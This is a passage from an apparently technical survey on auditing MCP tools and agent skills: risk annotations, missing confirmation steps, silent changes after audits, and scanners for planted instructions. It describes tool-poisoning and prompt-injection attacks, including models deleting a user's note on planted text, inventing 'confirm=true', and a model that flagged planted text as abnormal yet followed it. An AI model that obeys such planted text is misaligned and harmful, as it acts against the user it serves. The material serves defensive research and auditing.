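If the tool uploads its input only once in 1,000 calls, the chance rises to about 90 percent. Many effects depend on specific conditions rather than chance. The productivity-suite server changed its metadata after three calls, and other tools might respond to a date, a file type or signs that they are running in a test. Repeating a call with a small file 1,000 times won't trigger an upload that happens only with files over 10 MB.

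Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this problem by planting faults in simulated tools. Their program missed most of them. In 29 of the 33 misses they analysed, one of the written claims covered the fault, but none of the test calls exposed it. On tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, the program couldn't test 96 of 180 claims because no call reached the situations they described.

Results also vary between runs. Ananto and colleagues ran ToFu three times with the same settings and got 436, 428 and 427 warnings, but only 342 appeared in all three runs. Most of the 253 confirmed bugs appeared within a minute of testing, but 22 took longer, up to 70 minutes.

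The recording can also be incomplete. SandScope can't detect a marker after a tool has encrypted, compressed or summarised it, so a reply with no visible marker may still contain private data.

A record of a passed test should therefore list the tool's version, the inputs, the settings and accounts, and what the auditor monitored. Reading the code, if it is available, can help the auditor choose better tests. In the PDF converter, an auditor who saw the line that sends the file to `upload_url` would realize that a missing-key error had stopped the test too early and that the test needed to be repeated with a working account.

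## What tools and skills declare about risky actions

Running a tool to find out whether it deletes files is slow and can cause damage. Auditing would be easier if developers declared such risks in a standard form. MCP's annotations let them do this for tools, and agent skills have a field that looks similar but works differently. Developers often leave both out, and most host applications ignore the annotations.

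### Three possible values

| Annotation | Meaning when true | What a client should assume if it is missing | What a client can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False: it may make changes | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something | True: they may | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False: repeating it may be unsafe | Retry after a failure |
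| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems | True: it does | Treat the output as untrusted |

According to the Model Context Protocol's C# reference, the destructive and idempotent annotations matter only for tools that aren't read-only. "Destructive" is used narrowly, as the opposite of "additive", so a developer could honestly set `destructiveHint` to false for a tool that sends email, because sending a message deletes nothing.

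Each annotation can be true, false or missing. Clients should treat false and missing the same way for `readOnlyHint`, but not for `destructiveHint`. A client should assume that a tool may delete things if `destructiveHint` is missing, but a client that trusts the server may skip the warning if it is false. A program that stored a missing `destructiveHint` as false could therefore cause a client to skip the warning for a tool that the developer never marked as safe. The C# kit avoids this by using a variable type that can also be empty, as Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* shows.

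Some software fills in annotation values that the developer didn't set. In an example from the documentation of PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, the developer sets only the first two annotations, but the definition that the framework produces contains all four. The added values match the protocol's defaults, so a client should treat the tool as it would if they were missing. However, an auditor who reads the definition can't tell which values the developer chose.

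### A census of 98,291 tools

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) counted annotations on the remote servers in MCP's official registry. Their snapshot from 27 July 2026 listed 18,688 servers. They excluded about half because these had no remote address and would have had to be installed and run. They sent a `tools/list` request to the other 9,234, and 4,838 returned at least one tool.

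One publisher, listed as pipeworx-io, ran 1,274 of these servers and supplied 45 percent of the tools. All its tools had all four annotations, so the results change a great deal without it:

| | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| All four annotations | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| Read-only, not destructive, idempotent, open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| Not read-only, with `destructiveHint` set | 12.9% | 11.7% |
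| Not read-only and marked destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The second column better shows what developers usually do, because the first counts one publisher's template tens of thousands of times. The second column still gives more weight to publishers with many tools, and neither column reflects how often agents use the tools.

The researchers didn't call any of the tools, so the census measures what developers declare, not whether it is true. The 39.9 percent of tools with the most common combination may not all be read-only, since some could have undeclared side effects. The 3.1 percent marked as destructive is not an estimate of how many tools can do harm, because many tools have no annotations.

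### Who asks before a destructive call

Either the host or the server can give the user a chance to stop a destructive call. The host can request confirmation before it sends the call, which the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends but doesn't require. The server can request confirmation through elicitation, an MCP feature in which the host passes the server's question to the user, but only if the host supports it.

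Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined both sides by reading source code. They took 1,000 repositories from the official registry, made up of the 200 with the most GitHub stars and 800 chosen at random. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. This is broader than MCP's definition, since it includes sending email. Language models then sorted a sample of the destructive tools into five tiers:

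| Tier | What the server does before the tool runs | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing, and the tool isn't marked destructive | 70% |
| T1 | Nothing, but the tool is marked destructive | 20% |
| T2 | Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user if the host allows it, and otherwise runs | 0.2% |
| T4 | Refuses unless a person has approved | 0.5% |

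An estimated 90 percent of destructive tools therefore have no server-side confirmation (95 percent confidence interval 82 to 95 percent).

The confirmation in T2 is often an argument such as `confirm=true`, which offers little protection. Yao and colleagues built a server for deleting notes and planted text in its list of notes that told the model to delete a note the user wanted to keep. Four of the five inexpensive models they tested tried to delete it at least some of the time. When the tool required `confirm=true` and the planted text didn't mention it, the models supplied it anyway and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts. The fifth model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never tried. Stronger models might also resist, but a server's developer can't assume that users will have one.

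Hosts often don't require user approval either. Of 41 open-source hosts and kits for building agents, 32 had no approval step in a default setup, including 16 of the 25 finished applications. Another seven required approval even for ordinary calls, so marking a tool as destructive made no difference in these 39. Qwen Code left the decision to a language model, and Codex CLI was the only one of the 41 to take `destructiveHint` into account.

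*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) found an approval step in 37.2 percent of 1,723 applications on GitHub. Yao and colleagues found some kind of check in a similar share, 9 of 25 applications (36 percent), but they looked only at the default setup, while Majeed and colleagues looked for an approval step anywhere in the code.

Some developers seem to assume that the client will ask for confirmation. The developer of the exchange tool that skipped its promised confirmation may have assumed this. According to its instructions, a server that controls mapping software skips its own confirmation "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

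Yao and colleagues paired each destructive tool in their sample with each host application and found that no one had to approve the call in 60.7 percent of pairs. They calculated that if every host supported elicitation, the share would fall only to 56.7 percent, because few servers use it. If every host asked for approval unless a tool was marked read-only or non-destructive, the share would fall to 5.4 percent.

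Under this second rule, a missing value leads to a prompt, so annotations have influence even if many developers never add them. But users would also have to approve harmless tools in 82.6 percent of pairs, up from 32.5, and might start to approve prompts without reading them. The remaining 5.4 percent are tools that the models judged destructive but the developers had marked as safe. Some of these markings may be honest, since MCP's definition lets a developer mark an email tool as non-destructive.

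### What the search missed

To find tools worth reading closely, Yao and colleagues used a program that looked for clues such as "delete" in a tool's name, a destructive annotation or code that asks for confirmation. They then tested the program on 40 random repositories, where two language models listed every tool. The models listed 1,519 tools, 319 of them destructive. The program flagged 54 of the destructive tools, a recall of 17 percent. It failed to extract 131 from the code, often because developers had registered them in unusual ways, and extracted the other 134 without flagging them.

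The program's misses also skewed the result, because it used confirmation code as a clue and so was more likely to find tools that ask for confirmation. About 28 percent of the destructive tools it flagged were in T2, so a study that relied on those alone would have put the share without server-side confirmation at no more than 72 percent, instead of 90. Collecting more repositories would not have fixed this. An auditor who uses a program to choose what to examine needs to check a random sample of what it passed over, as the correction to DCIChecker's recall also showed.

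The check still misses any tool that both language models overlooked. Forty repositories are also too few to divide the 90 percent reliably between T0 and T1, and the interval for T0 runs from 43 to 88 percent. Two people separately reviewed 60 tools from the main sample and agreed with the models on the tier of 58. They disagreed with the models on whether five of the tools were destructive, each time because they considered the action, such as renaming a project, reversible or harmless.

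### What skills pre-approve

An agent skill can do as much harm as a tool, because its scripts run with whatever access the agent already has. There is also more to read, since a skill's instruction file can be several pages long. In the settings at the top of this file, the author can list tools under `allowed-tools`. In at least one major agent, the listed tools then run without a confirmation prompt, and the skill can still use all the others, even though the field's name suggests a limit.

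Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, compared this field with what skills can do. They collected 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, leaving out the most and least popular ones. A language model, usually Claude Haiku 4.5, read every file in each skill and listed the kinds of access it found evidence for. Half the skills could run shell commands, which can do almost anything the user can do on the machine.

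Of the 6,061 listings with readable settings, only 770 (12.7 percent) pre-approved any tools. For these, the researchers compared the five kinds of access that both the field and the model's list could express:

| Pre-approved tools compared with the skill's apparent reach | Listings | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 166 | 22% |
| Too narrow | 300 | 39% |
| Too broad | 147 | 19% |
| Too narrow in some ways, too broad in others | 157 | 20% |

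59 percent of the lists left out something the skill could do, and 39 percent included something it didn't appear to need. Pandey and colleagues call these omissions understatement. Understatement isn't necessarily a fault, because an author who leaves shell commands off the list keeps the confirmation prompt for them, which is safer. Lists that are too broad are more worrying because they remove prompts without a reason. The field also can't list passwords or access keys, although 13 percent of the skills showed evidence of using them.

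The rate of understatement was 88 percent on ClawHub and 31 percent on skillsmp, even though authors on ClawHub used the field almost twice as often.

Pandey and colleagues also ran nearly all the skills in a sandbox. Among the skills with a list, 91 used at least one of the five kinds of access, and 54 of those used a kind that wasn't on their list. This is weak support, because most skills ran only once and weren't compared with a run without the skill. In the few comparisons, the agent used the shell even when it didn't have the skill. The researchers' company, Metano Labs, built the scanner, which no outside party has evaluated.

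A search for malicious skills would miss most of the high-exposure ones. The scanner rated 1,621 skills as having high or critical exposure, meaning they could do serious damage if something went wrong, and found no sign of bad intent in 1,306 of them.

### Checking skills together

*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a program of the same name that checks skills both individually and in combination. The program first scans for malicious code, then lists the capabilities described in a skill's documentation and, separately, those found in its code. Each entry pairs a resource with a type of access, such as reading files. The program then classifies the skill as matching, over-declared, under-declared or mixed.

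To find dangerous combinations, SkillProbe labels each skill by its inputs and outputs, then applies nine rules for dangerous pairs. One rule covers a skill that outputs passwords paired with a skill that sends data over the network. Because SkillProbe works from labels, it doesn't have to test every possible group of skills.

Guo and colleagues ran SkillProbe on the 2,500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub and report that over 90 percent failed a rigorous audit. But 59.8 percent of the skills were approved with minor findings, and only 30.4 percent received the stricter verdict of "conditional". The verdict also depends on the auditing model. On the same 20 skills, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated 45 percent as conditional, while GPT-5.2-Codex rated 5 percent as conditional.

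The researchers also found that 499 risky skills form a single network with 75,373 links, which they take as evidence that the risks are systemic. However, they link any two skills that take part in the same type of attack, even if neither could pass anything to the other, so 250 skills that share one attack type produce 31,125 links. The network is evidence that certain risks are common, but not that an attack could spread through it.

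In *SkillSeam*, Kang (2026) tested whether an agent loads the right skill from a collection by introducing one fault at a time into a well-organised set. When a second skill for recording expenses replaced an unrelated one, the agent chose the duplicate first in 15 of 32 tasks. Replacing clear conditions for use with vague labels raised the number of tasks with conflicts between skills from 3 to 30 out of 32.

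Some faults looked worse in an audit than in use. When two skills had descriptions covering the same tasks, an agent asked to look for conflicts reported one in 14 of 16 cases, but the wrong skill handled only 3 of 32 ordinary tasks. The main tests used one model and small samples, and none involved dangerous actions. Overlapping skills could still matter for safety, because each skill has its own list of pre-approved tools. If only one of the two pre-approves shell commands, whether the user is asked for permission could depend on how the request is worded.

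### Structured declarations or prose

A declaration in a fixed format is easier to audit than free text. A simple program can find every missing value, whereas surveys of description text need a language model to judge each description. A claim with a fixed meaning is also easier to test. If a tool marked read-only changes a test file, the marking is false, but almost nothing could contradict a description like "Process some data". A host can also act on a structured value automatically, as Codex CLI does.

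The main drawback is that a few fixed values can't describe many real tools accurately. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* documents an `execute_sql` tool that can create or delete a dataset, depending on the command it receives, but one annotation has to cover both. If the developer marks the tool as destructive, users get warnings about harmless commands, and if not, they get no warnings about deletions. A sentence in the description could explain the difference, but a host couldn't easily act on it.

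Trofimov and Novikov give another example, in which an agent pays an invoice but the confirmation gets lost. `idempotentHint` can indicate whether it is safe to pay again, but no annotation can indicate whether the agent can reverse the first payment or how to check whether it went through.

More annotations would help with some of this. In March, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers listed five open proposals for new annotations, including one for tools that handle secrets. They ask whether each new annotation would change what a client does. They also recall that the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers questioned during the original review how a client could use information it can't trust.

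A fixed format doesn't answer that objection, and if hosts start to skip prompts for tools marked as safe, developers will have a reason to mark unsafe tools as safe. But a host needs evidence only for claims that would remove a prompt. It can accept an unknown developer's claim that a tool is destructive, since the worst result is an unnecessary prompt.

For skills, Pandey and colleagues propose that a marketplace or independent assessor supply that evidence. The assessor would work out a skill's capabilities from its files and sign the result for that exact version. The signature would show who assessed which files, but the assessor could still have missed something the skill can do. Pandey and colleagues haven't built or tested such a system.

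## How tools and descriptions change after an audit

An audit result applies to the text, code and server that the auditor examined, and all three can change afterwards. A developer can rewrite a tool's description or schema, or change the code without updating the text. A server's name can also start pointing to a different machine. Auditors can detect many of these changes automatically by comparing fingerprints of the text or repeating old calls, but neither method catches every change.

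### How a result goes out of date

Changes to the metadata are the easiest to see. In version 0.1.34 of the Desktop Commander server, the tool `execute_command` accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) points out that every old call still worked, but that a safety rule written for one shell might not hold for another. Skills change too. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) traced 3,159 skills in 856 repositories and found that most revisions changed a rule or procedure.

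A tool's code can also change while its description stays the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, compared releases of two servers whose relevant metadata had not changed. An older release of the reference server for Git treated one argument as a command-line option and created a file, while a newer release rejected the same call. An older release of DBHub, a database server, changed data even in read-only mode, while a later one refused to. Both updates fixed faults, so an audit of the older release would be too harsh on the newer one. But an operator who went back to the older release would bring the fault back, and the description would not show it.

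A server's version can change even between the model writing a call and the call running. If a request to create a repository omits the `private` field, version 1.4.0 of GitHub's server makes the repository private and version 1.3.0 makes it public. If the model writes the call for 1.4.0 and an operator switches back to 1.3.0 before the user approves it, the approved call requests a public repository. Kim and Kang reproduced this with the real releases, sending the requests to a recorder instead of GitHub. Setting `private` explicitly prevented it.

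### What the official registry records

According to Model Context Protocol, developers can't edit the metadata of a published version in the official MCP registry and must publish a new version instead. An auditor can therefore compare a server's versions, but only on the fields the registry stores. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded all 72,606 version records for the 21,643 servers listed in August 2026. The records contain a short description of the server, the packages to install and the addresses of any remote servers. None contains a tool definition, so a developer can rewrite every tool description on a server without the change appearing in the registry.

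Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1 percent had changed at least one of the recorded fields. Kraishan classifies 40.6 percent as having changed silently, which means their identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. This sounds worse than it is, because any rewrite of a server's description counts, even a corrected typo, and about nine in ten of the silently changed servers had a rewritten description. Silently changed servers also make up only about 17 percent of the whole registry, because most servers have published only one version.

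More worrying, 370 servers (4.2 percent) kept the same name but moved their remote address to a different host. MCP doesn't notify clients when this happens. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine migrations and doesn't claim that any were malicious, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. A client could store the host's name when the user approves the server, and ask for approval again if the host changes.

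Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, measured how fast the records change, using 120 snapshots of the same registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026. The registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers in that time. Bharti hashed each server's full record and, separately, its description, a blurb of at most 100 characters about the server as a whole. Models don't read this blurb when they choose a tool. A developer could plant instructions in every tool description, and the server would still count as unchanged.

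### The compounding error

On a typical day, 1.465 percent of the full records changed. An auditor might use this rate to predict how many records will have changed after 30 days:

$$1 - (1 - 0.01465)^{30} \approx 35.8\%$$

The measured figure was 11.9 percent. The formula overestimates because it applies the daily rate to servers that haven't changed yet, when many of the changes came from servers that had changed before. In a registry of 100 servers where the same server changes every day and the others never do, the daily rate is 1 percent. The formula gives 26 percent of servers changed after 30 days, but the true figure is 1 percent.

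The real registry shows a milder version of this. Of the 18,748 servers that Bharti observed often enough, 4,652 accounted for all 15,805 changes, and the other three quarters never changed. The 5 percent of servers that changed most often accounted for 61 percent of the changes.

| Days | Records changed, predicted | Records changed, measured | Blurbs changed, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35.8% | 11.9% | 3.3% |
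| 60 | 58.7% | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 | 73.1% | 19.1% | 6.9% |

The 30-day figures are the most reliable. Only servers from the first days of the panel, when the registry was much smaller, could be followed for 89 days.

### Which servers to check again

Since a few servers produce most of the changes, an auditor with limited time might recheck only those. Bharti tested this by ranking servers on their changes during the first 44 or 60 days, then checking which servers changed later. The top 5 percent included 19.3 percent of the servers whose blurb later changed in one test and 21.5 percent in the other. These figures cover only servers already in the registry at the time of the ranking.

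Past changes help predict future ones. Of the servers that changed their blurb in the first half of the panel, 13.8 percent changed it again in the second half, compared with 2.8 percent of the others. But in the 44-day test, only 613 of 12,193 servers had ever changed their blurb, so the top-ranked 5 percent (609 servers) included nearly all of them. That left little basis for ranking the rest, and most later changes came from the much larger group with no earlier change.

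A ranking also can't include servers that arrive later, and these made up about half of all the servers that changed. New servers change most often. In one group that Bharti followed from arrival, full records changed 20.2 times per 1,000 server-days in the first week and 6.9 times in the tenth week. An audit done on the day a server appears is therefore especially likely to go out of date.

Bharti recommends using hashes instead, much as Invariant Labs proposed for user approvals. When a server's text no longer matches the hash stored with its verdict, a program marks the verdict as out of date and sends the new text for review. In the last 30 days of the panel, this method would have required about 39 reviews a day. Bharti would also sweep the whole registry to cover new servers and the many that rarely change. A weekly sweep would require about 2,700 reviews a day, and a monthly one about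 630.

Bharti runs a commercial scanner of registry descriptions and so stands to gain from regular rescanning, although the main figures come from data that anyone can download. Of the scanner's own 18,543 verdicts, 747 applied to text that the registry no longer carried. About half of these were out of date from the start, because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. The first count was 781, but 34 of those were false alarms, because one program removed surrounding spaces before hashing and another left them in.

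### Changes to the tools themselves

To study tool definitions over time, researchers have to get them from the servers or their code. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,273 past versions of 515 servers from npm. Between each server's earliest and latest versions, 32.5 percent of the original tools were modified and 22.1 percent were removed. These figures cover each server's whole history, so they can't be compared directly with Bharti's monthly rate.

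Remote servers also stop working. Liu and colleagues ran weekly tests of servers hosted on Smithery, and the share that worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 percent over 12 weeks. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) contacted 1,000 addresses from the official registry twice, a month apart, and the number they couldn't reach rose from 40 to 119. Some of these failures may have been temporary outages, but auditors can't recheck a server while it is unreachable.

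Liu and colleagues then tested how changes to servers affect agents. They had a language model edit the code of 123 servers over five rounds, for example by adding a tool or rewriting a description, and told it to keep the original functions working. Agents attempted 201 tasks before and after the edits, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 (13.7 percent) and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18 (14.4 percent). Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by only about 5 percent, and newer models' scores may fall less.

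In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original description of `get-tickets` asked for a station's name or code, and the agent found all the trains between the two cities. The new description added that another tool could look up the station code. The agent used that tool and then searched for trains between just two stations, which cut its score from 10 to 5. The added sentence was true, so an auditor comparing the description with the tool's source code would have found nothing wrong.

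The benchmark is weaker evidence about real updates. Liu and colleagues compared the current version of each of 50 servers with a real earlier one, and GPT-5.4 scored 6.63 on the earlier versions and 7.56 on the current ones. They take this as confirmation that changes harm agents, but the agent improved after the updates, which may be because the tasks needed tools that the earlier versions lacked. The comparison shows that a test result for one version may not hold for another, but it doesn't show that updates usually make agents worse.

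An auditor can ask a server for its tool list and hash the tool definitions as easily as registry blurbs. The request should be the same each time, because under the July 2026 version of MCP a server can return different tools depending on what the client says it supports. Deciding what to do with the alerts is harder. Ameur and colleagues examined 604 releases of 39 servers and found that a client that hashed whole definitions would have asked for approval again 2,004 times. In 807 of these cases, only a description or title had changed.

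The program SchemaCaps would have prompted users 645 times. It prompts them when the new schema lets the agent send something the approved one didn't, or when it can't determine whether it does. This is a sensible way to spare users needless prompts, but it ignores changes to descriptions, where an attacker would plant instructions. An auditor needs those 807 alerts, and could have a program compare each new description with the code before a person looks at it.

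In September 2026, Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight clients, developer kits and scanners, and found none that asks for approval again when a tool's schema starts to accept more, though they couldn't determine the behaviour of two, Claude Desktop and Cursor. Visual Studio Code stores each approval under an identifier based on the tool's name, so the approval still applies after the schema changes. *ETDI* (2025) had already described how a changed tool triggers no new prompt if it keeps its name and approval depends on that name.

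### Replaying old calls

A hash of the definition can't reveal a change in the code behind it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, look for such changes by replaying calls. When someone first approves a tool, their program, also called ProbeID, sends it a set of valid calls and stores the replies. Later it sends the same calls again, removes details that are expected to vary, such as timestamps, and calculates the average difference:

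$$D = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\big(f(x_i),\, r_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $m$ calls, $r_i$ is the stored reply and $f(x_i)$ is the new one. The difference $d$ runs from 0 for identical replies to 1 for completely different ones.

The researchers replayed calls to 59 tools on 16 public servers eleven times over 77 days. Seven tools changed by more than their normal variation, although every server's version number stayed the same. Three were weather tools, whose answers ought to change. Another tool recommends Amazon Web Services documentation, and its replies drifted until, by day 55, they were completely different from the stored ones. The other three gave different error messages after the researchers reinstalled their servers, probably because the installer had picked a newer version of a library they depend on. None of the changes appeared malicious. The results show that a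 server's behaviour can change even when its version number is fixed, but 7 in 59 isn't a rate of harmful change.

Chen and colleagues also used ProbeID to check tools before allowing an agent to use them. They replaced four servers with altered copies that had the same metadata but sometimes returned wrong values, and ran 16 tasks with Qwen2.5-32B, an old model.

| | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
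| Calls that returned a wrong value | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Tasks with at least one wrong value | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |

The gate never refused an unaltered server in this test, but each check took about 500 calls. A simpler version, which tests only whether each reply exactly matches the stored one, did about as well with 32 calls per check. This version suits a calculator better than a search engine, whose replies vary even when the server is unaltered.

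Refusals also leave work undone. In one task, the gate refused all seven calls the agent made to the servers under test, so the agent had to work without those servers. It is unclear how much this harmed the final answers, because the benchmark rated every task a success with or without the gate, even when the agent had received wrong values.

Harmless updates also cause refusals. In a separate test, ProbeID rejected all 16 tools whose error messages the researchers had reworded, and five of seven local tools whose replies had gained an extra field. Someone then has to decide whether the new behaviour is acceptable and record new replies, which amounts to another audit.

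### What hashing and replaying miss

| Change | Hash of the tool definition | Replayed calls |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions in the description, same code | Detected | Missed |
| New optional argument | Detected | Usually missed, because the old calls don't use it |
| Different answers, same definition | Missed | Detected if a stored call triggers the change |
| Secret copy of each email, same reply | Missed | Missed |

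Replaying stored calls misses changes that those calls don't reach. In the gate experiment, one altered tool calculated a property of a matrix that the agent had created earlier. ProbeID's calls named matrices that didn't exist, so the original and the altered copy returned the same error every time.

It can also miss changes that the calls do reach, if they are rare. To avoid refusing good tools by chance, ProbeID tolerates a difference above the tool's normal variation of up to

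$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2m}}$$

The gate allows an average difference of about 0.24 for 32 calls and 0.06 for 512. A tool that gives a completely wrong answer to one call in twenty has an average difference of about 0.05, so it would usually pass even with 512 calls. When the researchers altered about one input in twenty on 22 local tools, the gate accepted 14 of the tools.

Replaying also depends on the first set of replies, so if the tool was already malicious when someone approved it, ProbeID will treat the malicious behaviour as normal. Because the calls really run, the auditor needs a test copy that can be reset for any tool that writes or sends something.

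The last row of the table describes postmark-mcp, whose success message would have been the same before and after the theft began.

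## How accurate scanners for planted instructions are

Companies and research groups have built scanners that look for tool poisoning, the planting of instructions in a tool's metadata. In the tests closest to that task, the scanners missed most attacks. Most other published comparisons measured something else, such as how well the scanners find insecure code.

A poisoned description can still state correctly what the tool does. The tool in Invariant Labs' first demonstration did add two numbers, as its description said. A description can also be misleading without telling the model to do anything, as with the echo tool that returned `SECRET_KEY`.

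*When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) defines poisoned metadata more broadly, to include exaggerated claims, imitations of other tools and requests for unnecessary information. Its example of an unnecessary request is a restaurant booking tool that asks for health data, supposedly to prevent allergic reactions. A search for planted commands would not flag this tool.

### How often agents obeyed planted text

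*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) was the first benchmark for tool poisoning on real MCP servers. (A different Wang led the survey of 10,831 servers.) The researchers took 353 tools from 45 working servers, generated 1,348 malicious test cases from three attack templates, and tested 20 agent setups. The attacks succeeded 72.8 percent of the time against o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. More capable models were often easier to attack, which the researchers attribute to their being better at following instructions. The highest refusal rate, from the agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was below 3 percent.

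These models are now long out of date, so the rates are only of historical interest, but the problem probably remains. In the 2026 experiment by Yao and colleagues, four of five inexpensive models tried to delete a note because of planted text, though that text was in a tool's output rather than its description.

The host also affects the result. *When MCP Servers Attack* reports 15 trials of one poisoned tool for each combination of host and model. With GPT-4o, the attack always worked in fast-agent, an open-source framework, and never in Cursor. Giving fast-agent Cursor's system prompt cut the success rate from 100 to 6.7 percent. But Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 followed the planted text every time in Cursor, so that prompt did not protect every model.

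A model can also detect an attack and still follow the planted instructions. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) examined the reasoning that hosts displayed for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model identified the planted instructions as abnormal, then concluded that proceeding was preferable. The same model might therefore do better as a scanner, where it only has to judge the text.

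### Planted text in public registries

In mid-2025, Li and Gao also used a program called MCPInspect to search four registries for poisoned descriptions. They started with a stock phrase that tells a model to disregard its earlier instructions, split it into a verb, an adjective and a noun, and listed synonyms for each. MCPInspect searched for combinations of these words and for labels that attract a model's attention, such as "important".

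On mcp.so, the researchers found six suspicious cases. Four were demonstrations of the attack, and the other two were tools whose descriptions contained instructions for the model to call another tool. Across all four registries, they found 18 suspicious servers, most of them also demonstrations. Their percentages for other flaws imply about 31,000 servers in total, so roughly 0.06 percent were suspicious.

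That figure could be too low, because a word list misses any attack that uses different words, and Li and Gao didn't measure how many it missed. But a smaller search had a similar result. Northecho, an independent blog, reports no confirmed poisoning in 1,139 servers. Its pattern search produced seven matches, including two security tools whose descriptions contained the phrase they search for.

Poisoning does occur, as the productivity-suite server showed in August 2026, but its rarity makes accurate scanning difficult. If a share $\pi$ of servers is poisoned, and a scanner has a recall of $r$ and flags a share $f$ of harmless servers, then

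$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose 0.06 percent of servers are poisoned, and a scanner catches 95 percent of them and flags only 1 percent of the harmless ones. About 19 out of 20 of its warnings would be false. For half its warnings to be right, it could flag no more than about one harmless server in 1,750. SpiderRating reports that its own scanner's rule for prompt injection (text planted to redirect a model) was right only 1.2 percent of the time.

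### When an instruction is legitimate

One of the two tools on mcp.so that weren't demonstrations lists a user's emails. Its description also includes an instruction for the model to call `mark_email_as_handled` after finishing the task, to remove the message from the inbox.

Li and Gao counted this as a risk because of a fault in Cursor. When two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor always ran the one listed first, even if the model had chosen the other. If another server offered its own `mark_email_as_handled`, the call could go to that server instead. Cursor's developers acknowledged the behaviour but classified it as a functional issue.

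Planted instructions look like ordinary workflow guidance. Developers have good reasons to tell a model which tool to call next, and the rubric Hasan and colleagues used scores descriptions higher for explaining when to use a tool. Scanners often wrongly flag this advice as an attack. In *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt reviewed 27 alerts from a pattern search of 433 tools and judged only six to be genuine concerns. Standard guidance such as "You MUST call this function first" triggered all eight of the prompt-injection alerts.

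An auditor therefore has to judge what an instruction asks for. Some questions help:

- Does the user's request need this step?
- Does the instruction concern the server's own tools, or does it change how the model uses someone else's?
- Would it send data to a place that has no use for it?
- Does it tell the model to hide anything from the user?

Invariant Labs' adding tool fails on nearly all of these, since adding two numbers doesn't require reading private files. The email tool does much better. It names what appears to be a companion tool and hides nothing, but a user who asked only to see new messages might not want them removed from the inbox. The developer could fix this by telling the model to remove a message only if the user asks.

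### Patterns, model judges and code analysis

The simplest scanners compare metadata with fixed patterns. One mode of Cisco's mcp-scanner does this with ten sets of rules for suspicious wording. Such a scan is fast and gives the same result every time, but an attacker can read the public rules and choose wording that doesn't match them.

Other scanners use a language model to judge the text, the code or both. A model can detect a reworded attack, but it costs more and may give different results on the same input. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, using GPT-4o, took about ten minutes and $0.50 per server in the 2025 tests. At that rate, scanning the 18,688 servers in the official registry one after another would take about 130 days and cost around $9,300, though newer models may be cheaper.

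The third type of scanner analyses code. Semgrep looks for risky code patterns, and more elaborate tools trace whether an argument from the model can reach a sensitive operation, such as a system command. These tools find vulnerabilities in the code, but not instructions planted in a description.

Many products combine these methods. Invariant Labs' mcp-scan, for example, uses patterns and analyses how information could pass between tools. It must start a server to read that server's metadata, so any malicious startup code runs before the scan is complete.

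### Tests with malicious servers

*When MCP Servers Attack* generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack, and scanned them with mcp-scan and AI-Infra-Guard. Of the 120, mcp-scan detected four, all with poisoned tool descriptions. AI-Infra-Guard did well on malicious code, catching all ten servers that attacked during startup, but it caught only four of the ten with poisoned tool metadata.

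This is the most direct test of scanners on planted text, but it is small. The generator built all its servers from a pool of ten malicious tools covering several kinds of attack, so the ten poisoned servers probably contained only a few different texts. The test also had no harmless servers, so it couldn't measure how often either scanner raises false alarms. Both scanners may have improved since September 2025.

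In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a newer scanner, Cisco's mcp-scanner, on more data. They had tampered with real MCP servers and recorded what happened when an agent used them. They then ran the scanner on the tool lists from 1,871 sessions, with only its fixed patterns and no model judge. It flagged 15.9 percent of the 731 sessions in which an attack took effect and 16.3 percent of the others, so it did no better than chance at telling them apart.

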